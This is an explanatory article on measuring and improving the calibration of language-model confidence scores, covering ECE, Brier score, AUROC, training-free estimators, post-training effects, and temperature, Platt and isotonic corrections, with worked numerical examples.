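# Retraining a model for calibrated confidence, or estimating confidence with its weights unchanged

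## What is a calibrated confidence score, and how is it measured?

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that an AI model's answer is correct. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are often badly calibrated, as are vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, asked twelve language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, short factual questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. On average, stated confidence differed from accuracy by 49 percentage points for the best-calibrated model and 84 for the worst.

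Developers can retrain a model so that its confidence matches its accuracy, which is known as calibration-tuning. Or they can leave its weights unchanged and derive a confidence score from its output probabilities, its repeated answers to the same question, its own assessment of an answer, or its internal activations.

### How a model arrives at an answer

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones. Strictly, it predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In their example the text so far is "so long and thanks for", and the network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and a few other tokens less. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. After "all", the token "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the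 continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For an input $x$ and an output made up of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, the general rule is

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid x)=P(y_1\mid x)\times P(y_2\mid x,y_1)\times\cdots\times P(y_T\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1}).$$

Each additional token multiplies the answer's probability by a number no greater than 1, so long answers tend to look improbable. The usual fix is to take the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens. This gives about 0.58 for "all the".

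This number measures how likely a particular wording is, and a correct answer usually has several wordings, so it can understate the model's confidence in the answer. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, give the example of adding a synonym of an existing option to a multiple-choice question. A sensible model splits the original option's probability between the two, so each gets a lower probability than the original had, although the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

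Before generating text, a vision-language model passes the image through a separate network, the visual encoder, which cuts it into patches and turns them into vectors (lists of numbers) that enter the language model as visual tokens (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). In Gemma 3, an open model from Google, an image of 896 × 896 pixels becomes 4,096 patches, which the system averages down to 256 visual tokens (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The model then generates text as a text-only model does, except that every next-token probability also depends on the visual tokens. Any score that can be computed for a text answer can therefore also be computed for an answer about an image.

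### What the score is for

A score helps a system decide whether to give an answer at all. Wu and colleagues put this in terms of costs. A correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how bad an error would be. If an answer is correct with probability $p$, giving it earns on average

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

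which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. The rule that follows is to answer when the confidence score reaches $t$ and to abstain otherwise. At $t=0.9$, one error wipes out the gain from nine correct answers.

In a clinic or a law office, abstaining may mean sending the case to a person. An agent is a program in which a language model takes actions through other software. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes how the confidence score can determine whether an agent acts, asks the user or stops. A system can also use scores to choose among answers. In one set-up that Wu and colleagues tested, the model lists several candidates with a probability for each, and the system keeps the most probable.

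Picking the best of several candidate answers requires only that the scores rank them correctly, but a threshold such as 0.9 is useful only if about 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are correct.

### Calibration and discrimination

Let $C$ be the confidence score, and let $Z$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A score is perfectly calibrated if $\Pr(Z=1\mid C)=C$ for every value it takes. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, and a score can have either property without the other. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that is right 70% of the time and has a confidence of 0.7 on every answer. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Conversely, a score of 0.52 on every correct answer and 0.51 on every wrong one separates them perfectly but is poorly calibrated, since 0.51 suggests about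 an even chance of being correct and those answers are always wrong.

Researchers mostly report expected calibration error (ECE) for calibration, AUROC for discrimination, and the Brier score, which reflects both. All three require only a confidence score for each answer and a grade of right or wrong. Multiple-choice answers can be graded automatically, but a person or another model has to grade free text. Even so, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

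Ten invented answers, seven right and three wrong, are enough to compute all three measures by hand:

| Confidence score | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap between score and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

**ECE.** The calculation sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the share of answers in its bin:

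$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

With one bin for each of the three values, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.13, where zero is ideal. The result depends on the bins. With two bins split at 0.5, the answers scored 0.9 and 0.6 share a bin. The 0.9 scores are too high and the 0.6 scores are too low, so the errors nearly cancel and the ECE drops to 0.03, although no answer or score has changed. The ECE estimate also has a sizable error on small test sets.

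**Brier score.** This is the mean squared difference between the score $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 or 0:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2.$$

The four correct answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, and the wrong one contributes 0.81. The three correct answers at 0.6 contribute 0.16 each, and the wrong one contributes 0.36. The wrong answer at 0.2 contributes 0.04. Dividing the sum, 1.73, by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.173, where lower is better. Nearly half of the sum comes from the wrong answer at 0.9. The Brier score also favors reporting the true probability of being right, because an answer that is right with probability $p$ and has the score $s$ has an expected penalty of $(s-p)^2+p(1-p)$, which is smallest when $s=p$.

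**AUROC.** The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but the curve is unnecessary here. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the measure as a bet: draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(s^{+}>s^{-})+\tfrac12\Pr(s^{+}=s^{-}),$$

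where $s^{+}$ is the score of the correct answer and $s^{-}$ that of the incorrect one. Seven correct and three incorrect answers make 21 pairs. The wrong answer at 0.2 ranks below all seven correct ones, for 7 points. The one at 0.6 ranks below four and ties with three, for 5.5. The one at 0.9 ties with four and ranks above three, for 2. That makes 14.5 out of 21, or 0.69, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

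Now suppose the same ten answers were scored differently. Every answer could get a score of 0.7, or each could get the actual accuracy of its group, so that 0.9 becomes 0.80, 0.6 becomes 0.75 and 0.2 becomes 0.

| Scores for the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.13 | 0.173 | 0.69 |
| Always 0.7 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| Each group's actual accuracy | 0 | 0.155 | 0.69 |

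The constant 0.7 has a better ECE than the original scores, even though it contains no information about any particular answer, but the original scores have a better Brier score. Replacing each score with its group's accuracy removes the calibration error and leaves AUROC unchanged, because the groups stay in the same order. Calibration still matters when the scores determine which answers the system gives. With $t=0.9$ in the rule from Wu and colleagues, a system using the original scores gives all five answers scored 0.9. The four correct answers earn 4 points and the error loses 9, so abstaining throughout would have been better.

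The Brier score combines the two properties. In a standard decomposition, it equals reliability (the squared calibration gaps, averaged over the answers) minus resolution (how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy) plus a term that depends only on the overall accuracy. For the original scores, that is 0.018 − 0.055 + 0.210 = 0.173. For the constant score of 0.7, reliability and resolution are both zero.

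Real models can give confidence scores that are nearly constant. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared verbalized confidence, which the model writes out as a phrase such as "fairly confident", with the agreement among ten sampled answers. On 842 questions, verbalized confidence had the lower ECE, 0.033 against 0.068, but half the resolution and a worse Brier score, 0.171 against 0.147. Most of the verbalized scores were near the models' overall accuracy of 28%, which keeps ECE low whether or not the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. This effect follows from how ECE is calculated, so it also applies to larger models, though the exact figures may not, because the models tested had at most 7 billion parameters.

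The Brier score has its own weakness when one of the methods being compared changes how often the model is right. A retrained model can get a better Brier score simply because it answers more questions correctly. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows that a model with constant confidence $q$ and accuracy $a$ has a Brier score of $q^2+a(1-2q)$. With $q=0.9$, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% cuts the score from 0.33 to 0.17, even though the confidence is still 0.9 for every answer.

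### Four levels of intervention

Replacing 0.9 with 0.80 in the example required grading the model's answers and fitting a correction to the grades, but the model itself was not changed. Methods of obtaining a confidence score differ in whether they need graded answers, fit a correction, or change the model.

A model's weights are the numbers inside its neural network that training sets, often billions of them. Pretraining sets them first by having the network predict the next token across huge amounts of text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and, in many cases, to reason. Any such further training is called fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of computation, so many researchers use a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter instead. MBZUAI's *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (2026) describes this as freezing the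 original model and training a small addition to it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 grid of weights, a rank-8 adapter has about 66,000 trainable numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Attaching an adapter still counts as changing the weights, because the network computes something different while the adapter is on.

Call the model whose answers receive the scores the answering model. The four levels are then:

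| Level | What someone fits to data | Graded answers | Answering model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fitted | Nothing: the score comes straight from probabilities, samples or self-assessment | Not needed | Unchanged |
| Fitted correction | A small function that maps raw scores to better ones | Normally needed | Unchanged |
| Fitted probe | A small classifier that reads the model's internal states | Normally needed | Unchanged |
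| Changed weights | The model itself, or an adapter attached to it | Normally needed | Changed |

The best-known correction is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by one fitted number before they become probabilities. In a single study, Kapoor and colleagues tested prompts alone, a probe trained on the last layer of a frozen model, and LoRA adapters. They used about 20,000 graded answers for training and held out 2,000 to fit a temperature.

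A method can leave the answering model's weights unchanged without being "training-free". Corrections and probes do this, but they need training and usually labels. Papers use the term "training-free" inconsistently. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) defines training-free methods as those that leave the model's weights unchanged, yet it lists probes, which also do so, as training-based. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) classifies methods that use hidden activations as training-free. Training also doesn't always require labels. *SupportCal* (2026) is label-free but still fits a temperature parameter, using pretrained models as a reference instead of graded answers.

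Correcting a model's confidence scores without changing its weights cannot alter its answers, so its accuracy stays the same, as *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) points out. Intervening on the model itself can change both accuracy and calibration.

Anything fitted to data needs to be tested on separate data. Researchers use training data to set the weights of a model or probe, validation data to choose between versions, and test data only for the final measurement. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, split each set of 500 questions into 300 for training, 100 for calibration and 100 for testing. The ten-answer example breaks this rule because its corrected scores are tested on the same ten answers they were derived from. Their ECE of zero was therefore guaranteed and doesn't show how well calibrated the scores would be on new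 answers.

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before a run, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) or the rank of an adapter. Methods that fit nothing also have hyperparameters, such as the number of answers to sample and the wording of the prompt. A researcher who picks these settings by checking which work best on graded answers is still using labels. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) gave every training method the same initial adapter and the same order of questions for a given seed, and averaged the results over three seeds. Without these controls, two runs of the same method can give different scores, and one method can appear better than another because of its seed.

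## What can be read from a model without fitting anything?

The main training-free estimators for text, which fit no parameter to data, differ in what they take as input:

| Estimator | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Token likelihood | Probabilities of the generated tokens | A probability for the whole text, or an average per token |
| P(True) | Probabilities of "True" and "False" after a follow-up question | A number from 0 to 1 |
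| Verbalized confidence | The model's own statement about its answer | A number, or a hedge that another model turns into a number |
| Sample agreement | Several answers to the same question | The share of answers that agree |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers, grouped by meaning | An entropy, which is low when the answers agree |
| CoCoA | Token probabilities and several answers | An uncertainty value that needs rescaling |

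Token likelihood, P(True) and CoCoA need access to token probabilities, which some companies don't provide. The others work through an ordinary chat interface.

### Token likelihood

The score that takes the least computation reuses the probabilities that the network computed while writing the answer. On open-ended questions, several wordings can share an answer's probability, so this score can understate the model's confidence and even favor a wrong answer. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, writes "Canberra" with probability 0.4, "It's Canberra" with 0.2, "The capital is Canberra" with 0.1, "Sydney" with 0.2 and "Melbourne" with 0.1. The model's confidence in Canberra is 0.7, but no single wording gets more than 0.4. If it spread the same 0.7 evenly over five wordings, each would have 0.14, and "Sydney" would be the most probable text.

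Length normalization (taking the $T$-th root) keeps long answers from looking improbable because they are long, but it also lets predictable words mask an uncertain one. Suppose that in "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the first five words have a probability of 0.99 each and the last word, which carries the answer, has a probability of 0.5. The length-normalized likelihood of the sentence is 0.88, compared with 0.5 for the one-word answer "Canberra". An ordinary average of the six probabilities is 0.91, so it is even less sensitive to the uncertain word.

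Scoring only the answer's own tokens avoids the filler, but it fails when the model reasons first. The reasoning usually determines the final answer before the model writes it, so the answer's tokens have probabilities near 1 even if the reasoning went wrong. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested five open models on math word problems from GSM8K, SVAMP and the harder GSMHard. For Qwen3-8B-Thinking, the ECE of the answer-token score equaled the error rate on all three, which happens when the score is essentially 1 for every answer, right or wrong. On GSMHard, for example, the model got 81% right and the ECE was 0.190. The reasoning tokens were more informative. In a plot for Llama-3.1-8B, the average token probability drifted upward over the course of responses that ended in a correct answer and downward in the others.

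### P(True)

Any answer, however long, can become a true-or-false question. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models propose an answer and then judge whether it was true. In the form that Ma and colleagues use, the score is

$$P(\text{True})=\frac{P(\text{"True"})}{P(\text{"True"})+P(\text{"False"})},$$

where both probabilities are for the next token after the follow-up question. If "True" has 0.30, "False" has 0.10 and other tokens share the rest, the score is 0.75. The wording of the answer no longer splits the probability, because a single token carries the verdict.

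*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) used the same formula with "Yes" and "No". For Gemma-3-4B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the division raised the AUROC from 0.520 for the raw probability, barely better than guessing, to 0.775 for the normalized score.

Kadavath and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that these self-assessments were well calibrated when the prompt contained worked examples, and less so without them. The worked examples must include correct verdicts, so this version needs some graded answers. Models also judged an answer better when they were first shown several others they had sampled. A remaining weakness is that models tend to find their own answers plausible.

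In newer models, the scores often cluster at the extremes. Xie and colleagues used the score to decide when Qwen3-4B should look up the answer to a trivia question. Only about 6% of its answers scored between 0.1 and 0.9, so moving the threshold from one to the other changes few of these decisions. About 25% scored below 0.1, and 69% scored 0.9 or more, although the model answered only 54% of the questions correctly.

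### Verbalized confidence

The model can also state its confidence as a number. The typical failure is that this number stays high when the questions get harder. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) compared nine models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o. The ECE of their stated confidence ranged from 0.025 to 0.230 on TriviaQA, and from 0.45 to 0.81 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen for their difficulty.

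Listing the correct answer among three wrong ones cut GPT-4o's ECE on SimpleQA from 0.450 to 0.037. Most of that drop came from accuracy rising from 35% to 73%, rather than from lower confidence. On TriviaQA, where GPT-4o was already right 90% of the time, the same change raised its ECE slightly, from 0.071 to 0.083.

A model's stated confidence can also be almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, asked Llama 3.2 3B for its confidence on GSM8K. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but its accuracy was 65%, and the AUROC was 0.548, close to the chance level of 0.5.

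Words such as "probably" and "might" are another form of verbalized confidence. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) told models to hedge their answers when, and only when, they were unsure. A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, then rated how certain each response sounded with any stated number removed. Its instructions included sample ratings of 0.8 for an answer beginning "I think" and 0.6 for one beginning "I'm not really sure about this". The second model put hedges such as "almost certain" and "unlikely" in a sensible order, but the researchers checked it only on a small scale.

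All these scores depend on the prompt, and Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that prompting alone is not enough for good calibration.

### Agreement among samples

To get the probability of a meaning, one would add up the probabilities of all the texts that express it. There are far too many to list, but sampling gives an estimate. Ask the model about Australia's capital ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and suppose the answers match the probabilities above:

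| Meaning | Sampled texts | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra" (4), "It's Canberra" (2), "The capital is Canberra" (1) | 0.7 |
| Sydney | "Sydney" (2) | 0.2 |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" (1) | 0.1 |

The simplest score is the share of the largest group, 0.7. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, uses all the groups. With $p_k$ as the share of group $k$, it is

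$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k,$$

which here is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. Treating every distinct wording as a separate answer would give 1.47. The difference is greatest when a model phrases the same answer in ten different ways: the entropy over wordings is then 2.30, the maximum for ten samples, and the entropy over meanings is 0. Semantic entropy can rank answers as it is, but it isn't a probability, so measuring its calibration requires some conversion to the range from 0 to 1.

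For math, a program can group the answers by comparing the final numbers. Grouping free-text answers by meaning requires another model, whose mistakes affect the score. Hobelsberger and colleagues skipped the grouping and averaged the similarity of every pair of answers. For the ten answers above, with a similarity of 1 for the same meaning and 0 otherwise, this gives 22 matching pairs out of 45, or 0.49, compared with 0.7 for the largest group's share. Such scores are low by construction. On TriviaQA, theirs averaged about 38%, although the model was right 51% of the time.

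Agreement scores cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. They also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, and Hobelsberger and colleagues found no temperature that was best on every dataset. Each score requires several generations instead of one.

CoCoA (confidence–consistency aggregation) combines agreement with token likelihood. In the version that Hobelsberger and colleagues tested, the uncertainty of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

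$$U(y)=-\ln P(y\mid x)\times\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(1-s(y,y_i)\bigr),$$

where $y_1$ to $y_M$ are sampled answers and $s$ is their similarity to $y$, from 0 to 1. In the Australian example, "Canberra" has a likelihood term of 0.92 and disagrees with three samples out of ten, so its uncertainty is 0.92 × 0.3 = 0.27. "Sydney" gets 1.61 × 0.8 = 1.29. If all the samples agree, the product is zero however improbable the wording, so a consistently repeated error still gets full confidence.

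To turn these values and the plain sequence likelihoods into scores, the researchers cut off the top 2% of each and rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 1. This requires no graded answers, but it makes each score depend on the other questions in the test set, so neither score is strictly training-free.

### How post-training changes the scores

The same estimator can be well calibrated on a pretrained model and badly overconfident on the chatbot built from it. Kadavath and colleagues found that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, where a single token gives the answer. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) followed the Pythia models through pretraining and found that calibration generally improved with model size and training time.

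The broadest evidence on open-ended answers comes from *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), which reports more than 650 evaluations on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers drew 50 answers, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the confidence score. Pretrained models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were almost always well calibrated, and small models were no worse calibrated than large ones. Models with further training were often overconfident.

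They also propose a reason. Pretraining penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Take a group of questions with two possible answers, where the model gives its favorite a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. Its average penalty is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7-0.4\ln 0.3=0.696.$$

Lowering the 0.7 to 0.6 would cut the penalty to 0.673. A simple adjustment would therefore improve any miscalibrated model, and long pretraining should already have made it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would improve it. They assume that pretraining makes all of these adjustments, and have only partial proofs that it does.

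The argument holds only if the network can predict, before it writes the first token, how its answers will be distributed over meanings, because it needs that prediction to make the adjustment. This is plausible for a question about a capital city but not for a math problem it has yet to work through. As expected from the theory, pretrained models lost their calibration on math and became underconfident when they reasoned step by step. The most common answer was nearly always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples.

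Xie and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning sharpens a model's probabilities because it rewards outputs instead of penalizing improbable text. Suppose, for example, that one answer is right 60% of the time, the alternative is right 40% of the time, and a correct answer earns 1. A model that gives the answers in those proportions earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while one that always gives the first answer earns 0.60. The reward therefore pushes the probability of the first answer toward 1, although that answer is still right only 60% of the time. Xie and colleagues expect a similar effect from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

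In the cleanest test, Nakkiran and colleagues compared Mistral-7B with a version fine-tuned on example conversations and another that was fine-tuned the same way and then trained with DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory because fine-tuning on examples uses the same penalty as pretraining.

Other results fit less well. When Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on example instructions, calibration got worse, and subsequent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did no further harm. The worse calibration after instruction training doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, which predicts calibration only on data like the training data, because they tested on other material. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B further with DPO and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They say in their abstract that both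 degraded the reliability of its confidence, but the average ECE over seven tasks fell, from 0.163 to 0.117 with DPO and 0.135 with GRPO. They attribute the drop to higher accuracy. AUROC fell with DPO, from 0.806 to 0.785, and hardly changed with GRPO. Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show what the first round did.

Tao and colleagues report that, contrary to the usual pattern, the post-trained Qwen3 models had better calibration and discrimination than the pretrained ones. However, their prompt asked for a short step-by-step analysis in a fixed format. Pretrained models are bad at following such instructions, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect pretrained models' calibration to fail on step-by-step answers. The safest reading is that post-training tends to make the probabilities of direct answers too extreme but can improve scores that depend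 on following instructions.

RLHF may damage calibration mostly by changing the scale of a model's probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature adjustment made their RLHF models fairly well calibrated on several tests, which suggests that RLHF had largely preserved the ranking of the answers.

### Which estimator is best?

The largest comparison, by Tao and colleagues, covered 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Each model gave one response per question, from which the researchers computed three scores: the length-normalized likelihood of the response, the stated number and the hedging score. Averaged over all the models, hedged wording beat the other two by roughly 10% on both ECE and AUROC. The average conceals large differences:

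| Model | Accuracy | ECE: likelihood | ECE: stated number | ECE: hedging | AUROC: likelihood | AUROC: stated number | AUROC: hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.074 | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.684 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Grok-3 beta | 0.774 | 0.164 | 0.081 | 0.097 | 0.703 | 0.790 | 0.774 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.722 | 0.153 | 0.165 | 0.183 | 0.615 | 0.712 | 0.729 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.697 | 0.149 | 0.228 | 0.218 | 0.688 | 0.689 | 0.705 |
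| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.248 | 0.579 | 0.663 | 0.356 | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.763 |

Hedging has by far its biggest lead on the smallest model, but part of that lead has little to do with hedging. Small models often ignored the instructions, and the judge rated those responses, many of which were wrong, as uncertain. On GPT-4.1, the likelihood was much better calibrated than hedging but was worse at ranking the answers. The researchers dropped an average of 17% of responses because they couldn't extract an answer or a score from them.

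For the Qwen3 models, Tao and colleagues also tested agreement among ten samples, which had the lowest ECE at every size. On Qwen3-32B, its ECE was 0.082 and its AUROC was 0.817. On Qwen3-0.6B, its AUROC was only 0.628, well below the hedging score's.

Ma and colleagues compared confidence scores on math problems, including some that need a single pass through the model and some that need more. Averaging token probabilities over the whole response gave a lower ECE than averaging over the answer tokens alone in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, and a lower ECE than P(True) in 12. But a score that barely varies can also have a low ECE. For Llama-3.1-8B, the whole-response average had an ECE of 0.053 on GSM8K, where the model got 82% right, and 0.457 on GSMHard, where it got 35% right. A score that stays near 0.8 regardless of difficulty would produce this pattern. On GSMHard, a constant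 score of 0.81 would have had a Brier score of 0.439, compared with 0.416 for the whole-response average, so the average contained only a little information about individual answers.

Monte Carlo dropout was the best-calibrated method on GSMHard for all five models. It keeps the response fixed, randomly switches off parts of the network in several further passes, and measures how much the probabilities of the answer tokens change. The researchers used 100 graded answers to choose the dropout rate separately for each model and dataset, so the method isn't training-free. The rate also greatly affects calibration. On the answers used for tuning, raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 increased Llama-3.1-8B's ECE on GSM8K from 0.159 to 0.510.

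Hobelsberger and colleagues tested only Llama 3.2 3B and got a third ranking. CoCoA had the lowest ECE on GSM8K (0.081) and on the reading test SQuAD (0.062). Sample agreement had the lowest on TriviaQA (0.134), and stated confidence combined over five answers had the lowest on the yes-or-no test BoolQ (0.146). Plain sequence likelihood discriminated best on GSM8K (AUROC 0.838) and tied with CoCoA on TriviaQA (0.841). However, the methods didn't always score the same answers. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 61% in the likelihood runs and about 51% in the agreement runs.

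These rankings conflict partly because the studies used different tasks and models, all of them older than the strongest models of late 2026. But they conflict even where the model and the benchmark are the same. With Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, Ma and colleagues got the lowest ECE from P(True), at 0.055, while Hobelsberger and colleagues got it from CoCoA, at 0.081. The two teams used different prompts, and the model got 78% of the problems right in the first study and 68% in the second. Neither team tested the method that did best in the other's study.

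## How far do small corrections and probes go while the weights stay fixed?

If a model's answers with a confidence score of 0.9 are right only 60% of the time, anyone who knows this can read 0.9 as 0.6. A fitted correction makes this adjustment with a formula learned from a calibration set of graded answers. A probe estimates confidence from the model's internal states instead of the score.

### Three ways to rescale a score

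For a multiple-choice question, the network gives each option a raw number, the logit, and the software converts the logits $z_1$ to $z_K$ into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same number $\tau$:

$$p_i(\tau)=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

A temperature $\tau$ above 1 evens out the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. Fitting the temperature means choosing the $\tau$ that minimizes the average of $-\ln p$ for the correct options in the calibration set. Setting $\tau=2.5$ largely repaired the calibration of Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF models, and the same value worked on three different tests.

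Stated confidence and sample agreement are single numbers with no logits behind them. Platt scaling turns such a score $s$ into log-odds, applies a straight line, and turns the result back into a probability:

$$g(s)=\sigma\!\left(a\ln\frac{s}{1-s}+b\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $a$ stretches or compresses the scores and $b$ shifts them all up or down. With $b=0$, this is temperature scaling for a question with two options, and $\tau=1/a$.

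Isotonic regression assumes no particular formula. Among all functions that never decrease, it picks the one closest to the grades $Z_j$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong) of the $m$ calibration answers:

$$f=\arg\min_{f\ \text{non-decreasing}}\ \sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(f(s_j)-Z_j\bigr)^2.$$

Suppose the calibration set has 100 answers scored 0.9, of which 60 are right, and 100 scored 0.6, of which 30 are right. The fits are then:

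| Correction | 0.9 becomes | 0.6 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, $\tau\approx 9$ | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Platt scaling, $a=0.70$, $b=-1.13$ | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Platt scaling converts the score 0.9 to its log-odds, 2.20, applies the line to get 0.70 × 2.20 − 1.13 = 0.41, and converts that back to a probability, $\sigma(0.41)$ = 0.60. Temperature scaling does badly because it can move a two-option score toward 0.5 but never past it, so no temperature can turn 0.6 into 0.3.

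### What rescaling does to the ranking

None of the corrections in the table changes the AUROC. Let $g$ be any strictly increasing function, which means that $g(x)>g(y)$ exactly when $x>y$. It follows that $g(x)=g(y)$ exactly when $x=y$. For a randomly drawn correct answer with score $s^+$ and incorrect answer with score $s^-$, therefore,

$$\Pr\bigl(g(s^+)>g(s^-)\bigr)+\tfrac12\Pr\bigl(g(s^+)=g(s^-)\bigr)=\Pr(s^+>s^-)+\tfrac12\Pr(s^+=s^-).$$

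The right-hand side is the AUROC of the original scores. Platt scaling with a positive $a$ and temperature scaling with two options are both strictly increasing.

Isotonic regression fits a function that never decreases but can be flat, so it can create ties between different scores. If the example also had 100 answers scored 0.95, of which only 50 were right, the function could not decrease from 0.9 to 0.95, so it would give both groups their joint accuracy, 0.55. This would raise the AUROC on the calibration set from 0.59 to 0.61, because the two groups were in the wrong order. But if they were in the wrong order only by chance, because the calibration set was small, the tie would erase a real difference and lower the AUROC on new answers.

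With more than two options, applying a temperature can also change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives its top option 0.70 on question A, with nearly all the rest on one other option, and 0.75 on question B, with the rest spread evenly over three others. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The top option then gets 0.60 on A but only 0.50 on B, so the model is now more confident on A than on B. Its choice on each question stays the same.

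*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of such corrections, covering dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. It ranks the methods by how much each lowers the Brier score. Applying a function to a score cannot add information about which answers are right, so any drop in the Brier score must come from better calibration. Any information the function loses raises the Brier score.

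Smooth functions did better than step functions. For yes-or-no predictions, the best three on average were Platt scaling on log-odds and two close relatives. Standard isotonic regression did worse than a variant that replaces the steps with sloping lines. Methods that sort scores into bins did well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse. More parameters did not reliably help. Matrix scaling, which fits $K(K+1)$ numbers for $K$ classes, hardly improved on a single temperature unless the fit included a suitable penalty on large values. Berta and colleagues tested no language models, so the methods may rank differently on them, but the argument about information holds for any score.

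### Why a corrected score can still be of little use

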